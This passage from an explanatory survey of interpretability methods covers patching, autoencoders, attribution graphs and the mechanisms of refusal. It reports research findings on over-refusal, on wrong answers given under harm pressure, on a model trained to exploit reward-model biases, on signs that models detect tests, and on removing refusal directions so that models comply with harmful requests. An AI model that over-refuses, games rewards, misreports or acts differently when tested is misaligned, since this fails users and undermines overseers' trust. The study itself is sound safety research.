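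Some features detect a concept but have little effect on the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. In the invented network, we could have predicted that (3, 0) would do nothing by checking which numbers the later layers use.

### Copying activations from one run to another

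Activation patching needs two prompts, preferably of the same length in tokens. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations. During another run on one of the prompts, the researcher replaces an activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one from the other prompt, then lets the model continue. The usual measure is the share of the difference in output that the copy transfers:

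$$r = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{receiving}}}{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{receiving}}}$$

Here $z$ is the score of a token that indicates the behaviour, such as the figurative word. In the invented network, the second number contributes 4 to that score for "The story leaked" and 2 for "The pipe leaked". Copying only the first number from the "story" run to the "pipe" run leaves the contribution at 2, so $r$ is 0, while copying only the second raises it to 4, so $r$ is 1. This locates the difference in the second number, which neither the probe nor the mean difference did.

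Researchers repeat the patching across layers and positions, and for individual attention heads or neurons, to map where the relevant information is at each stage. The copied values come from a real run of the model, so patching is less likely than steering to put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, though a mixture of two runs can still be unusual.

High values of $r$ are easy to overinterpret. At the position of "story", before the first layer, patching just swaps one word for another, so it would transfer the whole effect and reveal nothing about metaphor. A high value is more informative in later layers and at other positions, where the information has already moved on from the word that supplied it. Even there, the result applies only to the difference between these two prompts, so it doesn't show that the copied activation represents metaphor in general.

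### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes, mean differences and patching require the researcher to choose a contrast in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list the concepts in a network without such a choice. They became popular because individual neurons seemed hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The main explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

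A layer with two neurons could represent three subjects by using the vector (1, 0) for plumbing, (−0.5, 0.87) for politics and (−0.5, −0.87) for weather. These vectors are 120 degrees apart. Neither neuron stands for a single subject, since the first is used for all three and the second for both politics and weather. But if a text is about only one of the three subjects, the direction of the layer's vector shows which.

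A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions from a large collection of activations. It turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature values $f$, then uses the list to rebuild the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard form, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

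The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. For the two-neuron layer, a good encoder multiplies the activation by each of the three vectors. A text about politics gives −0.5 for plumbing, 1 for politics and −0.5 for weather, and ReLU leaves only politics. A text about both plumbing and politics gives 0.5 for each, half the true value. Superposition works well only when few of the overlapping concepts are active together, which is why the autoencoder is trained to produce sparse lists.

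The researcher then looks at the passages where a feature was most active and gives the feature a name, such as "Texas" or "apology". The name is a hypothesis, because a feature called "apology" may respond only to formal apologies, or to any sentence that contains "sorry".

The autoencoder shows that a short sum of directions can approximate the activation, but the approximation may leave out a lot. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually made the language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often reported the loss on a linear scale, which made the damage look small. A method that reconstructs activations badly can still find useful features, but a circuit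 built from those features might omit the computation that matters.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, mapped these connections in graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features across all layers take the place of the original neurons. It works somewhat like a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the feed-forward blocks do to their input rather than just reconstructing a single activation.

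The replacement model does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add error nodes that make up the difference. These nodes restore the right numbers, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model's run. These patterns determine how much each position draws from the others.

With the attention patterns fixed and the errors filled in, the input to any feature is close to the sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the tokens of the prompt. The program can calculate each contribution and draw it as an arrow. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 4 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature, 1 directly from "Dallas" and −0.5 from an error node, for a total of 7.5. The full graph is very large, so a program prunes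 the weak nodes and arrows, and a person groups related features.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first. The graph contained both a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a two-step route, in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

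Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph against the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

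The swap is strong evidence for the middle step. If the model had relied only on the shortcut, replacing "Texas" with "California" at that step would not have changed its answer to Sacramento. It was harder to get the desired answer when the replacement was not a US state, which suggests the mechanism is partly specific to states.

The smaller effects inside the network are less reliable evidence. During an intervention, the software holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. After that layer, a mechanism missing from the graph might dominate, or an indirect route in the graph might not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues call the second problem "mechanistic unfaithfulness", and they give the most weight to changes in the model's output. They also named and grouped the features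 before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

Holding attention fixed creates another gap. The graph can show what information attention moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why attention moved it there. That missing step could be the most important one for a behaviour that depends on finding the right earlier phrase, such as the first half of a metaphor.

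Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. They show that a particular mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but no number of hand-picked graphs can show how often the model uses it elsewhere.

### Descriptions in ordinary words

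Reading features and graphs takes practice. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A verbalizer, a copy of the language model with further training, receives the activation in place of a token and writes a description. A reconstructor, made from the lower layers of another copy, is trained to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, while ordinary gradient steps improve the reconstructor.

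The score is the fraction of variance explained, where $z$ is the description, $R(z)$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. Suppose each of the six sentences in the table is described only as "literal" or "metaphorical", and the reconstructor outputs the mean of that group. The squared errors total 8, compared with 23 for the overall average, so the score is $1 - 8/23$, or about 0.65. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on real activations.

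A high score does not prove that the description is true, because the two networks could develop a private code in which punctuation, for example, carries information to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Their training method makes a private code less likely, because both networks are first trained on readable summaries written by another model. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the score improved.

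The descriptions contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy for checking individual claims.

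These checks compare descriptions with the text, but the text doesn't show what the model is planning or assuming, so claims about that need other evidence. One test is to edit a description and see whether the model's output changes to match. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a coming rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the line. About half the time, the next line ended in "mouse" or "house".

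The edited description contained the word "mouse", which weakens this result. The vector might simply have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the description to say that the formula penalised even numbers. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it is much less likely that the vector simply boosted certain words. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

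Other methods can also check a description. In one case, researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model processed the question. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and the researchers later found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

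Some claims about a model's internal activity cannot be checked directly. Descriptions of that activity sometimes indicated that the model thought it was in a test, although it never wrote this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not look up what the model thought, so they changed conditions that should affect it. Such descriptions were more common for safety tests than for real conversations, and rewriting test prompts to be more realistic made them less common or left them unchanged. Their rate therefore moves in the expected direction, but a rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model considers a test 20 percent likely.

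Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, it might add conclusions that the original model never reached. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate evaluation, cautions that descriptions that seem wrong are also hard to disprove. If the text is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, the description is probably wrong, but it is hard to rule out that the activation contains something about dogs. The method is also too slow for researchers to apply to every token of a long conversation, because it generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation.

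### Neurons or learned features

All these methods need a unit of description, and researchers have debated the choice more intensely since October 2026. Many had given up on neurons as the unit by 2023. That year, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported neurons that respond to a single concept and signs of superposition in real language models. Other results were more discouraging. Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project could explain only about 1.7 percent of neurons even by its most generous measure.

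Cammarata, a member of that OpenAI project who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed position. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. On this view, many odd combinations arise because a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures come from preliminary audits. They depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what an auditor accepts as one job.

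*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea with more precise measures. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its feed-forward blocks into experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the selected experts at each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only this description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and used the description to simulate its strong activations token by token, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept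 that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, who use neurons to compare base and fine-tuned models, study what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas earlier researchers mostly studied what activates it. The "John" neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not by its output. This distinction largely reconciles the older findings with Shone and Dunlap's estimate that contributions are mixed in at most about 1 percent of cases.

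Researchers read a neuron's output with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a network's output would change after a small change in each number at an earlier layer. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, then uses the average to translate a vector from the middle of the network into the words it tends to promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy values that spoil the average, and built a version that mostly discards them. The 1 percent figure depends on the quality of this translation, and researchers could easily miss an effect that no single word expresses well.

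Shone and Dunlap address two further objections to studying networks through their neurons. The first is that the meaning of an activation seems to change from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that this is true, and that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, but that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

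In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9 percent. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Even if each neuron were perfectly labelled, nobody could read 286,000 labels for every token.

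inneratom-ai also questions Goodfire's choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert included, the model needs 12 percent of its active neurons, up from 7.8 percent. In models with experts, a component called the router sends similar tokens to the same expert. This can make neurons look selective when the router has done much of the sorting. The post found signs of it in two other models but has not yet tested the one Goodfire used.

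There are also good reasons to use learned features. A feature can combine the activity of many neurons into one unit that people can name. In the Dallas experiment, replacing "Texas" features with "California" features was enough to change the answer to the right city, and the graph was small enough for people to follow. Evidence from image recognition also counts against using neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older vision network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret late layers of InceptionV1, another older vision network, to its architecture, and reports that ordinary improvements made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.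 If AlexNet's architecture also explains its result, that result may not apply to current language models.

But learned features can also miss the cause of a behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that its developers had secretly trained to exploit the biases of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that linked this habit to the others. The natural language autoencoder reliably helped agents find this root cause, but the sparse autoencoder did not.

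Sparsity was once a main argument for learned features, but it no longer favours them so clearly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe the computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They then traced circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the replacement model and its error nodes. The better unit may depend on the task. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

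A network with readable neurons could still have superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that neurons respond to several things, from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. The Llama model with the "John" neuron has about 460,000 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the meanings would still overlap in the residual stream.

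The dispute over the correct set of parts matters less for research on a single behaviour, because directions, features and neuron outputs are all vectors in the same space and researchers can convert findings from one form to another. For example, a researcher who has found a refusal direction by subtracting mean activations can take its dot product with each neuron's output vector to see which neurons push the model along it. Anthropic's interpretability team has become less concerned with finding one correct set of parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team spent much of the past year moving from trying to decompose models completely towards work with nearer uses in safety, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

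## Declining harmful requests: from recognised harm to refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or ammonia alone, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal in an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and lead to a single output token.

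### From two cleaning products to "I"

The output token in this graph was "I", because Anthropic had trained Claude to open its refusals with "I apologize".

The path to refusal begins with features for single words in the request, such as "bleach" and "ammonia". These activate features for the danger of mixing bleach with ammonia or related household products such as vinegar. A separate group of features responds to the form of the conversation, in which a human has made a request and the assistant has to reply. Both groups activate features for harmful requests, which then activate features for refusing. The refusal features make "I" more likely as the first word of the reply. Lindsey and colleagues draw these last steps as distinct groups but describe the boundaries between them as fuzzy.

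A feature can respond to two words together and to neither alone if the network subtracts a fixed amount before it applies a threshold. In an invented example, $b$ is 1 if the request mentions bleach and 0 if it does not, and $a$ does the same for ammonia:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(3b + 3a - 4)$$

With only one of the substances, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. With both, the feature's activation is 2. The real danger features have many more inputs, but they also need a threshold or something like it to distinguish the mixture from its parts.

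To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model and recorded its most probable reply. When they suppressed the danger features, activity fell along the whole chain and the model wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning later, because the researchers had not suppressed those features on the words of the reply. When they suppressed the harmful-request features, the danger features stayed active, and the model wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.

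Suppressing the features for the conversation's format also removed the usual refusal, and the model opened with a warning about the mixture. In the graph, the assistant and refusal features inhibit the features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that intensive post-training towards one standard refusal had suppressed an otherwise appropriate warning.

### Why a list of forbidden words would fail

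A programmer could not get this behaviour by forbidding "bleach" or "ammonia", since the model accepts requests about either one. Forbidding the pair would stop the advertisement, but, like the lock-picking script, it would also block "Why should I never mix bleach and ammonia?" and let through an advertisement for bleach and vinegar. A complete list would need every dangerous combination. Covering 200 household products would mean checking $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$ pairs, and the list would still miss a request that named a brand of glass cleaner instead of ammonia.

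Learned refusals can fail in much the same way as a keyword list, by rejecting harmless requests because of their wording or subject. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts, and includes 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In *SafeEvo* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues used it before and after safety training. The base version of Llama-3-8B refused 0.8 percent of the safe prompts, but after ordinary fine-tuning on examples of refusals it refused 18.8 percent. For Qwen-2.5-7B the figure rose from 5.2 to 28.4 percent. Both models had apparently learned to refuse requests partly because they superficially resembled harmful ones.

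### What fine-tuning might connect

The bleach graph covers only one prompt. To see whether other refusals work similarly, Lindsey and colleagues estimated how strongly features influence one another across prompts in general. They found that features for particular kinds of harm, including assassination and blackmail, influence a general "harmful request" feature, which in turn influences refusal features. The features for particular harms were active mostly on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, with no assistant in it. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, they also found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused.

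Based on this division, Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, perhaps because articles about poisoning and blackmail require different predictions. Fine-tuning would then connect these kinds of harm to a general "harmful request" response, which triggers a refusal. As further evidence, they report that sets of features trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

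That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a feature-finding method could miss refusal features that the network has. Such a method learns the patterns that are common in its training text, and pretraining text contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on base models to find usable refusal features in two chat models.

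Experiments by Yeo and colleagues give better support for the order of the steps, from harm to refusal. They compared seven categories of harmful request in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated features that mattered in all seven categories as refusal features, and those that mattered only in some as harm features. When they suppressed the harm features, the activation of the refusal features fell by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. The refusal features kept about half their activation when the harm features were suppressed, so they probably have other inputs too.

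An earlier experiment separated the harm signal from the subject of the request. *Refusal mechanisms* used instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a pie", with either a harmless or a harmful object. The researchers copied an activation from a harmful run of Llama-2-7b-chat into the run about the pie. The model then refused, but its refusal was still about pie, which it said could be dangerous to make without proper training. After a similar change, it declined to explain how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being". The copied activation caused these refusals and the model produced the reasons afterwards, so the reason a model gives for refusing may have little to do with the cause.

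### Base models that refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, so fine-tuning cannot have made every connection between harm and refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions, formatted as a conversation with an assistant. On average, the models refused 48 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3 percent of harmless instructions, so the base models were responding to something about the harmful ones. Adding the chat version's refusal direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate above 88 percent, which suggests that they already had some means of turning this signal into a refusal.

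The models may have learned some of these refusals from other chatbots. Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data could have included its refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and that Qwen's developers had used text from their own models to train the next version.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better test because its web data are older than ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were blunt and lacked the long moral explanations of its chat version. Refusal directions also transferred less well between the two versions, so fine-tuning had probably changed the mechanism more. But LLaMA 1 is less capable than the newer models, which could also explain the difference.

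In a further check, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13 percent of harmful requests. When the requests followed a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help. One reader suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". On this view, a base model refuses because it predicts that the character it is writing would refuse.

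Yu and colleagues searched three base models for small sets of neurons that could produce refusals on their own. The complete models refused 48 percent (Llama-3-8B), 35 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 16 percent (Mistral-7B) of the harmful requests in one test set. Each model refused every request when it ran on only a set of less than 1 percent of its neurons, and refused none when it ran without that set.

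The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because the search selected neurons that produced this result. The test requests came from a different dataset, so the result didn't depend only on the examples used in the search. But a set of neurons that made the model refuse everything, including harmless requests such as cake recipes, would also score 100 percent on this test. Repeated searches of the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26 percent on average, so a base model doesn't seem to have a single refusal circuit that fine-tuning could switch on.

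Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked the directions for moral content through the training of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes checkpoints. The study compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. After 1,000 steps, the moral directions had a cosine of 0.869 with their final pretraining form, and this reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning turned them by about 40 degrees, and later training did not turn them further.

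Most of OLMo-3's refusal mechanism seems to have developed in post-training, though the base model had a weak precursor. The base model's weak refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's, an angle of about 81 degrees. That cosine is roughly twice the value expected from a matched comparison with no real connection, but it did not grow towards the end of pretraining.

These results rule out the strict version of the wiring hypothesis, in which fine-tuning creates the link between harm and refusal from scratch. They still fit a looser version, in which pretraining supplies the knowledge of harm and, in some models, a weak tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened that tendency in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, but it built much of the mechanism in OLMo-3 and perhaps LLaMA 1.

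### Wrong answers instead of refusals

Refusal features can also affect replies that don't contain a refusal. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. They then began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, and accuracy fell to 48.1 percent (62 of 129). The model often chose the wrong answer instead of declining.

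A model guessing between two answers would score about 50 percent, while one that always withheld the right answer would score 0. The result therefore looks more like confusion than consistent deception. However, the average alone is not enough to confirm this, because the model might have been firmly right on half the questions and firmly wrong on the others.

One of three possible explanations Goel and colleagues examined was that the harmful purpose changed which answer the model treated as true. To test this, they used a feature that is normally active on correct answers. The feature was less active after the harmful statement, but in 93 percent of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so the model usually still had the right information.

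They also considered whether the model might select the correct answer as usual and then swap it for a wrong one in a late layer. Some attention heads normally attend to the correct answer and carry its letter forward, and a late swap would not have changed that. But these heads frequently attended to the wrong answer, so something had already interfered with their attention.

The interference came from refusal features. Several features contribute to each query and each key, so the score that sets a head's attention is a sum over pairs of features. In simplified form, with only the two most important pairs, it is

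$$s \approx q_{\text{answer}} \cdot k_{\text{correct}} + q_{\text{refuse}} \cdot k_{\text{harm}}$$

The first product is positive and draws attention to the correct answer when the model has to choose one. The second involves a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Its product with features for harmful phrases is negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, while its product with the "correct answer" feature is negligible. The feature therefore seems to turn attention away from harmful content and to affect attention to the correct answer only indirectly.

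The scores and resulting attention in the table below are invented to show how this works, but Goel and colleagues measured the accuracies.

| Condition | Score, correct answer | Score, wrong answer | Attention to correct answer | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 4 | 1 | 95% | 100% |
| Harmful purpose | 4 − 4 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 38% | 48.1% |
| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed | 4 | 1 | 95% | 93% |
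| Harm signal raised on wrong answer | 0 | 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 | 92% | 81% |
| Harm signal lowered on correct answer | 4 | 0.5 | 97% | Not consistently restored |

Suppressing the single "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through those heads. Making the wrong answer appear more harmful also raised accuracy.

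The last row does not fit the simple account, in which the harm signal on the correct answer causes the problem and lowering it should solve it. Goel and colleagues suggest that many features and layers may contribute to this signal, so suppressing one feature leaves too much of it in place. They also found that parts of the activations not captured by any feature interact with "refuse and redirect", but they have not worked out how.

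This mechanism doesn't require a plan to mislead the user. A feature that directs the model from a harmful task to a harmless alternative is useful in conversation. For example, when somebody asks for help with a fake invoice, the model offers a template for a legitimate one, and Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern of feature interactions in that case. But when a question has only two options, directing the model away from the right answer leads it to the wrong one.

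The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Post-training therefore caused the behaviour, but it may have built the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations. Goel and colleagues leave this open and do not know whether particular training examples were responsible. Anthropic published the work as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

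### Unexplained causes and other models

Unexplained activity is also a problem for the graphs of ordinary refusals. In one example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a feature that might have caused a refusal was even more active on "How do I detect a bomb?", a question the model answered. When the researchers instead traced back from the early "harmful request" features, they mostly reached error nodes, so they could not identify the root cause of that refusal from the graph.

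Other models also change their answers when the context is harmful. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used such cases from Qwen3.6-27B to test methods for detecting lies, although it did not examine the attention heads responsible. *Did you lie?* (2026) estimated that roughly a third of the source questions in a similar collection from Llama 3.3 70B may be mislabelled. A checking model disagreed with the answer key for 34 percent of the samples marked as lies, compared with 13 percent of those marked as honest, so some of the supposed lies may be correct answers. Mislabelling is less of a worry for the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model could hardly have matched the key on all 129 questions if the key had often been wrong.

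The signals that lead to refusal also seem to vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 and found that refusal depended on a signal for harm and little on the model's other moral information. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on moral content more broadly. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, used a harm signal like OLMo-3's, but its reasoning could still change a refusal to compliance or the reverse.

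## Whether refusal is one mechanism or several

The bleach refusal involved separate features for the chemicals, their danger, the form of the conversation and the act of refusing. Yet in 2024 researchers found they could control refusal in many models by changing activations along one direction. Later studies found many other directions with similar effects, and several kinds of refusal.

### One direction in 13 models

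Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one group's mean activation from the other's, as in the metaphor example. They did this at every layer and at each template token that the chat software places between the user's request and the model's reply. Each difference was a candidate direction, so a model with 40 layers and five such tokens would yield 200 candidates. They tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

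Adding this direction to the activations at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B would normally list the health benefits of yoga, but with the direction added it declined, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

These tests show that the direction can cause refusal and that refusal normally depends on it. They leave open whether other directions can do the same, since the procedure kept one candidate and discarded the rest. Arditi and colleagues call their paper more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such a direction. They also warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, which would fit the reason Gemma gave about yoga. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", so a curt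 refusal and a kind one got the same score.

### Many directions that do the same job

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They began with a random direction and adjusted it so that adding more of it would make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it would make refusal less likely without changing answers to harmless requests.

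They then looked for whole sets of directions in which every direction met all three requirements. Each set starts from a few vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another and includes every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero. Such a set is called a cone. With two vectors it is a wedge, and with three it is shaped like the inside corner of a box. The weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, because a negative weight would work against refusal.

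The researchers tested 256 randomly chosen directions from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the researchers added dimensions, but more slowly in larger Qwen models. Larger models may have more room for these directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest one.

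A cone can arise from a single mechanism. For example, a network might refuse whenever the sum of two activations is above 4. A harmless request produces (1, 1) and a harmful one (3, 3). Adding (3, 0), (0, 3) or an even mixture of the two to the harmless activations raises the sum to 5, so the network refuses. Setting either activation to zero for the harmful request lowers the sum to 3, so the network no longer refuses. The two directions are at right angles and each passes both tests, even though the network computes only one sum.

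In the real models, directions at right angles were not even independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ meet it if removing $u$ leaves the activations' cosine with $v$ unchanged at every layer $\ell$, and the same holds with the directions swapped:

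$$\cos(h_\ell, v) = \cos(h_\ell^{\text{without } u}, v)$$

The search found several directions that approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal better than random vectors did. Changing several together had a larger effect than changing one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

The evidence is stronger for several inputs to refusal than for several complete mechanisms. The invented network's two directions could also pass the stricter test if it had thousands of other activations, because changing one number would then barely affect the overall cosine. Their effects would also add up, since both feed the same sum. The search also trained every direction to produce the same target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues say may have limited its ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

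### Registering harm without refusing

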